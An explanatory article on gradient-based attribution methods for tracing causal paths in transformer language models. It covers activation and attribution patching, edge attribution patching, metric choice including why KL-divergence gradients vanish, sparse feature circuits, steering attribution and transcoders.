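# Gradient-based attribution methods for tracing causal paths through neural networks

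## Networks as graphs, interventions and gradients

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much one internal part of a neural network contributed, on a given input, to the value of another part or to the network's output. They calculate these estimates from derivatives, which training algorithms compute anyway, and researchers link the parts with the largest estimated contributions into a graph of how the network reached its answer. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Much of it now concerns transformers, the architecture of current large language models.

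### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a list of numbers, the logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. Between input and output, the model holds one vector for each token position. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector equals the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

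Attention layers and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) take turns adding to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, leave out the normalisation steps and write the work of layer $l$ as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and its output is the sum of their outputs. Only heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one (these weights form its attention pattern), takes the weighted sum of vectors computed at those positions, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream. An MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result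 by a second matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits. Real models also divide the stream vector by a measure of its size before each layer and before the unembedding, which adds another nonlinearity.

Because layers only add to the stream, the output of a head in layer 2 reaches layer 30 directly as well as through everything in between. We can therefore draw the model as a graph with no loops. It has a node for every head and every MLP layer at every token position, and an edge from each node to all the later nodes whose input includes its output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that performs some task. For very small models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues expanded the product of the layers into a sum in which each term is one complete path from an input token to the logits. The shortest path runs from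 the embedding straight to the unembedding, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Heads and whole MLP layers are coarse nodes, and much recent work uses finer ones. A neuron is a single entry in the hidden vector of an MLP layer. One vector of weights determines when it activates, and another determines what it adds to the stream. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

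Features are an attempt to get around this. To find them, a researcher trains a separate network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's activations from a large dictionary of units, with a penalty that keeps most units at zero on any input. A transcoder is a variant that reproduces an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained up to 30 million features for one production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with roughly a hundred active at each token position.

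Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into subcomponents. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of one input direction and one output direction, and learns them so that only a few are needed on any input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this to MLP and other weight matrices.

### Swapping one activation

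The graph shows which nodes could influence which others. To find out which ones do on a particular prompt, researchers intervene on the model. The standard intervention is activation patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses an example in which the model must supply an indirect object. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early open model, completes with "Mary". The contrast prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct completion becomes "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the contrast prompt.

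Patching then takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores all its activations, runs it on the contrast prompt and records the metric, and runs it on the contrast prompt once more, this time overwriting the activation of one node with the stored clean value and letting the rest of the computation continue from there. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the resulting change by the gap between the two unpatched runs,

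$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{contrast}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{contrast}}},$$

which typically gives a number between 0 (the patch did nothing) and 1 (it restored the clean behaviour in full). When Nanda patched the residual stream in this way, position by position, the information about which name occurs twice sat at the repeated name in the early layers and moved to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

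The logit difference isolates the part of the model that selects between the names, because components that only predict that a name should come next raise both logits equally and cancel out. It also equals the difference in log-probability and is close to linear in the final residual stream, which suits gradient methods. It still includes a fixed bias towards "John", the more common token. Nanda found that this bias was about 1, against a total logit difference of 3, and that averaging over pairs with the names reversed cancels it. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over plain probability partly because probability can miss nodes that push against the correct answer.

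Every patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head at every position in a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Nanda estimates that the gradient-based alternative covers them all with about four passes' worth of computation, a 30,000-fold reduction. Patching neurons instead of heads multiplies the number of nodes by 256, to about 31 million. Edges are more numerous still, and Ameisen and colleagues report graphs with millions of edges even for short prompts.

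### From the swap to the gradient

The cheap alternative follows from the first-order Taylor expansion. Hold the prompt fixed and treat the metric $m$ as a function of one node's activation $a$. If an intervention changes $a$ to $a'$, then

$$m(a') = m(a) + (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the change times the slope as an estimate of the swap's effect. When $a'$ comes from another prompt, this method is called attribution patching. It takes less computation than making each swap separately because a single backward pass through the network gives the slope for every node.

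Now let the intervention delete the activation altogether, so that $a' = 0$. Rearranging gives

$$m(a) - m(0) \approx a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

and the right-hand side is gradient times activation. For a node whose activation is a vector, the product becomes a dot product. Nothing in the derivation requires $m$ to be the final metric, either. Put the activation of some later node in its place and the same formula scores an edge inside the network.

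The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much the target would change per unit change in the source. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, interpret it as a counterfactual estimate that relies only on a local, linear approximation. A feature that is inactive on the prompt can have a large gradient, but its attribution is zero because the gradient is multiplied by an activation of zero.

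If the target depends linearly on the source, the estimate is exact. Otherwise it can be too high or too low. If $m = a^2$ and $a = 3$, the slope is 6 and the score is 18, but deleting the activation would lower $m$ by only 9. If $m = \min(a, 1)$ and $a = 3$, the slope and the score are both zero, but deletion would lower $m$ by 1. Integrated gradients is one correction for such errors, and it averages the slope along the path from a baseline to the actual value.

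### Paths, direct effects and total effects

A source usually reaches its target by many routes, and the gradient adds them up. Du and colleagues give the general form of the chain rule, which they credit to Bauer (1974):

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial s} = \sum_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,t)} \;\; \prod_{(j,k)\,\in\, p} \frac{\partial k}{\partial j},$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,t)$ contains every directed path from the source $s$ to the target $t$. The derivatives inside the product are local, with each one covering a single step, and a path's share of the gradient is the product of its steps. Suppose a source $s$ feeds a middle node $h = 2s$, and the target is $t = 3h - 5s$. The path through $h$ contributes $2 \times 3 = 6$, the path that bypasses it contributes $-5$, and the gradient is 1.

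A realistic network has too many paths to list. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) count about $10^{28}$ in an image classifier with twelve hidden layers of 128 neurons. Backpropagation computes the sum over all paths without listing them. It reuses partial results, so its running time grows only with the number of edges. But it returns only the total, and no one can recover the 6 and the −5 from a total of 1. Du and colleagues replaced addition with a maximum in the same algorithm to find the strongest path in the same time. Liu and colleagues search for the strongest few paths by discarding groups that cannot contain a stronger path than those already found.

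Direct and total effects differ in which paths they include. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines both through interventions. The total effect of a node is the change in the output when one alters the node's activation and lets the consequences spread through the whole network. The direct effect is the change in the output when one makes the same alteration but holds all other nodes at their original values. In terms of derivatives, the total effect sums over all paths from source to target, and the direct effect sums over only those that pass through no other node of the graph. In the small example, the total effect is 1 and the direct effect is −5.

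Whether a route counts as direct depends on what the researcher chooses as nodes. In a graph of attention heads, a route that passes through another head is indirect. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use features as nodes and leave out heads, so a route from one feature to another through several heads counts as a direct edge if it passes through no other feature.

Derivatives split into a direct and an indirect part, because each path belongs to one or the other. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes the related point that paths with shared edges need no special treatment if the scores are signed and locally linear, because their contributions add. The effects of real interventions do not necessarily add, because removing a node changes what the remaining nodes compute. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) found that direct and indirect effects added up to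 approximately the total for the most influential heads of GPT-2 Small, but exact additivity is a property of linear models.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model, $y = x + f(x,u)$, in which $x$ normally equals the input $u$, to show how much the direct and total effects can differ. If $f = -x$, a later part of the network erases whatever $x$ contributes. The direct effect is intact but the total effect is zero, which the chain rule correctly gives as $1 - 1$. If instead $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and jumps to $u$ when $x$ takes any other value, the network repairs itself. Here too, setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged, but $f$ jumps exactly at the normal operating point, and no derivative taken there describes the jump. Both patterns appeared in a language model with 7 billion parameters. After the researchers knocked out an attention layer in the middle of the network, a later attention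 layer increased its output and later MLP layers suppressed the top token less. Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Computing a direct effect with backpropagation requires blocking the unwanted paths, which can be done with a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient leaves a quantity unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Its local derivative becomes zero, and so does the product of derivatives along every path through it. For example, consider a target $y = x\,g(x)$, where $x$ carries a signal and $g(x)$ scales it. The ordinary gradient is $g(x) + x\,g'(x)$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives $y + x^2 g'(x)$. With a stop-gradient on $g(x)$, the gradient is $g(x)$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives exactly $y$.

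Attention has this form because the attention pattern scales the vectors that a head moves, and both depend on the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues place stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the outputs of the MLP layers. The remaining connections are linear, and the input to each feature equals the sum of its incoming edges. They acknowledge that the graph accounts for the information a head moved but not for why the head attended to that position.

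### From pixels to paths

Gradient-based explanations of neural networks began with the input. Saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2013, take the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. According to Du and colleagues, Leino and colleagues extended the approach to internal units in 2018 by averaging the gradient with respect to a neuron over a collection of inputs. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) moved from neurons to whole paths in a small recurrent language model, and required the influences of all paths to add up to the influence of the input. The model had few enough paths, about 40,000, to rank them all. The transformer BERT had too many, so *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) used a greedy search over groups of paths. *Transcoders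 Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses learned features as nodes and works backwards from a feature one node at a time, which produces scores equal to input times gradient.

Researchers who agree on every derivative can still disagree about what a score on a path should measure. Liu and colleagues describe a toy network in which an input $a$ inhibits the output directly and excites it through a middle neuron. At some inputs the two contributions cancel, so a method that scores nodes gives $a$ a score of zero even though $a$ is active, while a method that scores paths finds two strong ones. McGrath and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with interventions, and ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensate when it is removed. Some researchers want a score to predict what happens when an activation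 changes, and others want the terms of a linear sum that holds at one particular input. Some methods divide the whole output into shares, and others look for the parts the behaviour requires.

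## Causal importance as the effect of swapping an activation

On the interventionist view, a node matters to a behaviour to the extent that replacing its activation changes the behaviour. Researchers can measure this effect directly by swapping the activation and running the model. A gradient-based score is a prediction of the effect, so the measurement can prove it wrong. Finding that an activation contains some piece of information is weaker evidence that the node matters, because the model may never use that information.

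The contrast input determines what the experiment isolates. To complete the sentence about John, Mary and the bag, GPT-2 Small has to recognise English text, work out that a name comes next, and choose between the two names. Nanda points out that changing only the repeated name in the contrast prompt leaves most of this work the same, so swapping activations between the prompts mainly affects the choice of name. A researcher can study that choice without understanding the rest, but the result holds only for prompts of this kind. Nanda mentions a head in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The head continues repeated text in one part of the circuit and attends to the previous token in another, and prompts that exercise only one function would not reveal the other.

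The direction of the swap matters too. Copying a clean activation into the contrast run tests whether the node is enough to restore the clean behaviour, while copying a contrast activation into the clean run tests whether that behaviour depends on the node. Suppose two nodes $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input. If the output is $ab$, restoring either node alone in the contrast run does nothing, but swapping the contrast value of either one into the clean run takes the output to zero. If the output is $a + b - ab$, which equals 1 when at least one node does, restoring either node in the contrast run brings the output back to 1, but swapping either one in the clean run does nothing. A score of zero in one direction therefore doesn't show that a node has no role in the behaviour.

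### Attribution patching

Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps from three passes through the network:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt, store every activation again, and compute the metric $m$.
3. Run a backward pass from $m$ on the contrast prompt and store the derivative of $m$ with respect to every activation. (Training takes derivatives with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.)

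The score of a node is the difference between its two activations times the gradient:

$$\hat{E}(a) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{contrast}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{contrast}}}.$$

The method estimates how much $m$ would change if one copied the clean activation into the contrast run. It works equally well in the other direction, using the gradient from the clean run and reversing the sign of the difference.

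Because the formula is linear, scores add up within a layer. The score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores, and the score of a head over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers do not add up, since part of the effect of a head in layer 7 may pass through a head in layer 8. The scores miss interactions too. When the output is $ab$, the clean-run gradient correctly predicts a change of −1 for removing $a$ and −1 for removing $b$, but removing both changes the output by only −1, not −2. Activation patching also misses interactions when it patches one node at a time. Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

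His argument for the approximation depends on the size of the patch. One head's output at one position is a small part of the residual stream, and most functions are close to linear over a small enough change. Patching the whole stream at a position is a large change that usually replaces many pieces of information at once.

Normalisation makes the problem worse. Dividing a vector by its length removes any change along the vector's own direction, so the derivative in that direction is zero. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so normalisation has little effect on the output of a single head but a larger one on a patch to the whole stream. Suppose a patch replaces the stream vector $(3, 0)$ with $(0, 3)$, and the metric is the first entry after scaling the vector to length 1. The patch lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the derivatives at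 $(3, 0)$ with respect to both entries are zero, so the estimated effect is zero. With a stop-gradient on the length, the derivative with respect to the first entry becomes 1/3 and the estimate is −1, which is correct here because both vectors have the same length. Nanda considers this remedy sound only if the model does not use normalisation as part of its computation.

Saturation is another source of error. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the gradient through it is nearly zero, but a patch may still be large enough to shift the weight to the middle of its range. Nanda expected the estimate to be least accurate in early layers, where many nonlinear steps separate a node from the metric, and most accurate near the end of a circuit.

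He compared the estimated and real effects of patches in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The estimates were good for head outputs, attention patterns and the outputs of most layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. He suspects that this MLP layer works as an extension of the embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so a point halfway between two embeddings may not represent anything. He had expected the estimates for the stream just before the output to be almost perfect, because little computation remains there, but normalisation made them inaccurate.

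This comparison covered one task in one small model, and Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which a researcher would test by actually patching the highest-scoring nodes. Checking a false positive takes one forward pass, but a node that wrongly scores near zero never gets checked. Two later refinements, AtP* and EAP-IG, try to reduce such errors.

### From nodes to edges

A list of important nodes doesn't show which of them feed into which. Path patching tests these connections, or edges. To test the edge from a source node $u$ to a target node $d$, the researcher replaces $u$'s contribution to the input of $d$, while every other node still receives the original output of $u$. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so patching every edge is even less practical than patching every node.

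The residual stream makes a shortcut possible. The input to $d$, call it $v_d$, is a sum in which the output of $u$ is one term. Adding a small vector to the contribution from $u$ has the same effect on $v_d$ as adding it to the contribution from any other source, so the derivative of the metric with respect to the edge equals its derivative with respect to $v_d$. A single backward pass gives this derivative for every $d$. Nanda sketched an edge score on this basis, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a search method called edge attribution patching. They copy contrast activations into the clean run, which gives

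$$\hat{E}(u \to d) = (u_{\text{contrast}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_d}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

Here $\partial m/\partial v_d$ measures only the influence that passes through $d$, as if $d$ read from a private copy of the stream. The score therefore combines the direct contribution of $u$ to $d$ with the total effect of $d$ on the metric. Each attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so three groups of edges end at each head. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$.

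Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a search algorithm that Conmy had developed with other colleagues. ACDC patches the graph's edges one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the metric, so it needs a new forward pass for every measurement. Syed and colleagues describe the number of passes as growing exponentially with the number of nodes, but one pass per edge implies growth closer to quadratic. Edge attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

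The comparison used three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand: the indirect-object task, completing a date range with a later year in GPT-2 Small, and docstring completion in a small model. For each cutoff, Syed and colleagues measured what share of the known circuit's edges a method recovered and what share of the remaining edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve summarises performance over all cutoffs. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two tasks and the largest average across all three. On the other task, ACDC did better with KL divergence as its metric.

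This result was odd because the faster method is supposed to approximate ACDC's measurements. On the docstring task the approximation was weak. Estimated and measured edge effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, but it mostly reflects scatter and gives little evidence that the estimates are uniformly too large. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the measurements varied by nearly the same amount.

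The worst outliers were edges that start at the embeddings. When the researchers gradually moved an embedding from its clean value to its contrast value, the metric followed a curve whose slope at the clean end overstated the total change. They suggest that averages of two embeddings are unusual inputs for the model, which agrees with Nanda's guess about the first MLP layer.

A method can rank edges usefully even when its individual estimates are poor, as long as the important edges score far enough from zero. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-derived circuits used as a benchmark are imperfect, and that none exist for behaviours nobody has studied yet. In the docstring model, they found that running ACDC on the edges that survived edge attribution patching did better than edge attribution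 patching alone, so they recommend filtering edges with the gradient first and then testing the remaining ones with real patches.

### Choosing the metric

The effect of a swap depends on the metric used to measure it, and some metrics make large effects look small. Nanda advises against using the probability of the correct token because it depends exponentially on the logits. For example, if the log-probability is −10 on the contrast prompt and close to 0 on the clean prompt, a patch that restores half of the difference raises the log-probability to −5, but the probability rises only to about 0.7%.

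The logit difference avoids this problem but cannot always distinguish building up the right answer from damaging the wrong one. In Nanda's example, the clean prompt asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower, the contrast prompt asks for the city of the Colosseum, and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Patching at either of two token positions raises the metric. He speculates that one patch brings in information about the Eiffel Tower, while the other only disrupts what the model had retrieved about the Colosseum. With symmetric prompts, where the metric runs from $-x$ to $x$, setting all logits to zero makes the metric zero, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour.

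KL divergence looks like a way around choosing particular tokens, since it compares the whole output distribution with the original one. It is also the metric that ACDC's developers recommended. If $p$ is the output distribution on the clean run and $q(a)$ is the distribution when a node has activation $a$, the divergence is

$$D(a) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i(a)},$$

where $i$ runs over the vocabulary. This works for real patches, but it fails for a gradient taken on the clean run. Differentiating gives

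$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial a} = -\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i(a)}\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial a}.$$

At the clean activation, $q_i = p_i$ for every token, so each fraction equals 1 and the expression becomes

$$\left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\sum_i q_i = 0,$$

because probabilities always sum to 1. Syed and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the fact that KL divergence is never negative and equals zero on the unpatched run. The clean point is therefore a minimum, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. The proof does not depend on the node, so the estimate is zero for every node and edge in the network, whatever a real patch would do.

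In a model with two possible output tokens, the estimate can miss a patch's entire effect. Let $z$ be the logit difference, so that the first token has probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and let $z = 0$ on the clean run. A patch that raises $z$ to 2 changes the probabilities from 50/50 to about 88/12, which gives a KL divergence of 0.43. The derivative of the divergence with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - 0.5$, which is zero at the clean point, so the estimate is zero.

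The problem comes from taking the gradient at $z = 0$, where the slope is zero. For a change from $z = 2$ back to 0, the slope at the starting point is 0.38, so the estimated change is −0.76. This overstates the true change of −0.43 but does detect an effect. Averaging gradients along a path between the two activations also includes points where the slope is not zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

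### Sparse feature circuits

Edge attribution patching can produce an accurate graph that is still hard to read, because heads and MLP layers do many unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied gradient estimates to features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

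$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is the fixed direction of that feature, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues made $\epsilon$ a node in its own right, which keeps the equation exact and gives the unexplained part of the computation a score.

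By the chain rule, the derivative of the metric with respect to $f_i$ is the gradient at $x$ projected onto $v_i$. One backward pass through the model therefore gives the gradient for every feature. If the code calculates $\epsilon$ as $x$ minus the reconstruction, raising $f_i$ changes the reconstruction and $\epsilon$ by equal and opposite amounts, so every feature gets a gradient of zero. A stop-gradient on $\epsilon$ prevents this cancellation but also interferes with the gradient that should reach earlier layers, so the researchers copy the gradient past the autoencoder.

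Attribution patching agreed well with real patches for most nodes. It underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, close to where Nanda had found problems. Marks and colleagues therefore scored nodes with a version of integrated gradients that used ten steps.

For an edge from $u$ to $d$, they multiply three factors: how far the swap moves $u$, how much $d$ responds to $u$, and how much the metric responds to $d$. This is enough when $u$ is in the residual stream and $d$ is in the attention or MLP layer that reads it, or when $u$ is in such a layer and $d$ is in the residual stream just after it. Between two successive points of the residual stream, the derivative of $d$ with respect to $u$ also includes routes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, which already have their own edges. The formula subtracts those routes:

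$$\hat{E}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_{w}\frac{\partial d}{\partial w}\frac{\partial w}{\partial u}\right)(u_{\text{contrast}} - u_{\text{clean}}),$$

with $w$ running over the nodes between $u$ and $d$ and all derivatives taken on the clean run. What remains in the brackets is the direct effect of $u$ on $d$.

The final graph keeps only the nodes and edges whose absolute scores exceed a threshold, usually 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. Marks and colleagues adjusted these thresholds for different behaviours, up to 0.4 and 0.04 for a circuit that continues number sequences. The size of a graph therefore depends partly on the thresholds the researcher chooses.

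The main test case was subject–verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". The graph for this construction contained features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, features that detect the start of the relative clause, and features at the end that promote singular or plural verbs. The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase in place of the relative clause shared over 85% of its features with this one.

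To measure faithfulness, the researchers set everything outside a circuit to its average value and calculated how much of the model's performance remained. Averaged over four kinds of sentence, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The comparison somewhat favors features, because an error node is a whole vector and can contain far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The graph that Marks and colleagues annotated for the athlete sentences was much less complete than the average suggests, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. The contrast with neurons is still disputed, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

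Marks and colleagues also tested whether such a graph is useful. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender alone. They scored each feature by estimating how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were set to zero, which needs no contrast prompts, and obtained a circuit of 67 features. After looking at the texts on which each feature was most active and the tokens it promoted, they judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and switched them off. Many of these responded to gendered names or pronouns.

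The table shows the results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignores gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
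| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed with the help of balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

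The improvement came from a real intervention, so it does not depend on the accuracy of the gradient estimates. The gradients were used only to produce a list short enough for a person to read. The neuron version failed because almost none of the neurons on its list had a meaning a person could recognise. Removing neurons with the help of extra labels still did much worse. However, gender is an easy cue to recognise, and the experiment does not test whether people could spot a subtler one in a larger model.

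### Steering strength in place of a second prompt

Attribution patching needs two values for each activation, which can come from the same prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares a model with itself under different amounts of steering. The experimenters add a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. With the standard prompt, the model sometimes answers yes when a vector is injected, but never otherwise. The experimenters want to find which features change its usual "no" to a "yes".

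Let $s$ be the strength of the injected vector and $A$ the activation of a feature. The derivative $\partial A/\partial s$ measures how strongly the feature responds to the injection, and $\partial m/\partial A$ measures how strongly the metric responds to the feature. Either one can mislead by itself, because a feature may respond to the injection without affecting the answer, or affect the answer without responding to the injection. Steering attribution multiplies them:

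$$\text{SA}(A) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial s}.$$

This is attribution patching that uses the derivative $\partial A/\partial s$ instead of the activation difference. If $A$ changes linearly with $s$, multiplying this derivative by the injection strength gives the exact difference between the activations with and without the injection.

The scores add up to the total effect $\partial m/\partial s$ over what the paper calls a complete cut. This is a set of nodes that all influence of the injection must pass through, and in which no node lies downstream of another. All the features of the residual stream at one layer, together with their reconstruction errors, form such a set. Since the derivatives change as the steering gets stronger, the researchers integrate from zero to the full strength $S$ and divide by the total change in the metric:

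$$\text{NI}(A) = \frac{1}{\Delta m}\int_0^{S} \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial s}\,ds.$$

These shares sum to 1 over a complete cut. The score of an edge from $u$ to $d$ has one more factor inside the integral, $\partial A_d/\partial A_u$, which accounts for the part of $u$'s response that passes through $d$.

Forward-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives from input to output, gives $\partial A/\partial s$ for all features in a single pass. Together with an ordinary backward pass, each step of the integral takes about as much compute as four forward passes, regardless of the number of features. Edges need additional passes, so the researchers calculate them only between the highest-scoring nodes.

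In Gemma3-27B, the scores ranked the MLP in layer 45 as the most important MLP layer. The graph for "bread" prominently included a feature in that layer that is normally active just before an emphatic "no". Direct interventions support these results. Replacing the layer's output with its average from runs without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any MLP layer. Returning fewer than 200 features of the "no" type to their uninjected values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting all the earlier features that suppress the "no" feature roughly doubled its activation, as the graph implies. These tests confirm the role of groups of features, but they do not test the individual edges.

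The researchers had selected the "no" features with a simpler score, which measures how strongly a feature's output pushes the final logits directly towards "Yes" or "No". The score identified features that affect detection at the "No" end of its ranking but not at the "Yes" end, where resetting the 200 strongest features made no meaningful difference to how often the model reported an injection.

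## Causal importance as a contribution in a locally linear model

Attribution patching makes errors where the network is nonlinear between the two activations it compares. An alternative is to replace or freeze the nonlinear parts first and compute the scores in the linear model that remains. In that model, the target's value on a given prompt is a sum, and a source matters because it supplies one of the terms. The gradient is the exact coefficient of that term, so the score is the source's exact contribution in the linear model rather than an estimate of the effect of swapping activations, and computing it requires no contrast prompt. All the approximation is in the substitute model, which has to imitate the original.

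### Transcoders

MLP layers are the main obstacle to writing a target as such a sum. A feature before an MLP layer influences a feature after it through many nonlinear neurons, so the derivative between the two features depends on the input. In an example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, patching on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when the Polish one is active.

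A transcoder takes the place of the MLP layer. From the layer's input $x$ it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training fits $\text{TC}(x)$ to the real output of the layer while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

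The only nonlinearity is now inside each feature. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token position is

$$A_{i \to j} = z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

This is a contribution to the preactivation of $j$, the input to its ReLU. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt; the dot product is a fixed weight computed from the trained transcoders.

The fixed weights let researchers study a feature without looking at any text. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix gives the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects mainly Polish surnames. The researchers also tried to work out what randomly chosen features respond to without seeing the prompts. They traced one feature back to semicolon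 features at the current token and to features for a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between citations, and the texts that activate it most did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

These weights are harder to use in larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues point out that millions of features share one residual stream, so features never active together can still have a large weight between them. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes game names, many had no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active removes much of this interference. It also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time. Attribution graphs for single prompts avoid the interference, since they include only features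 active on the prompt.

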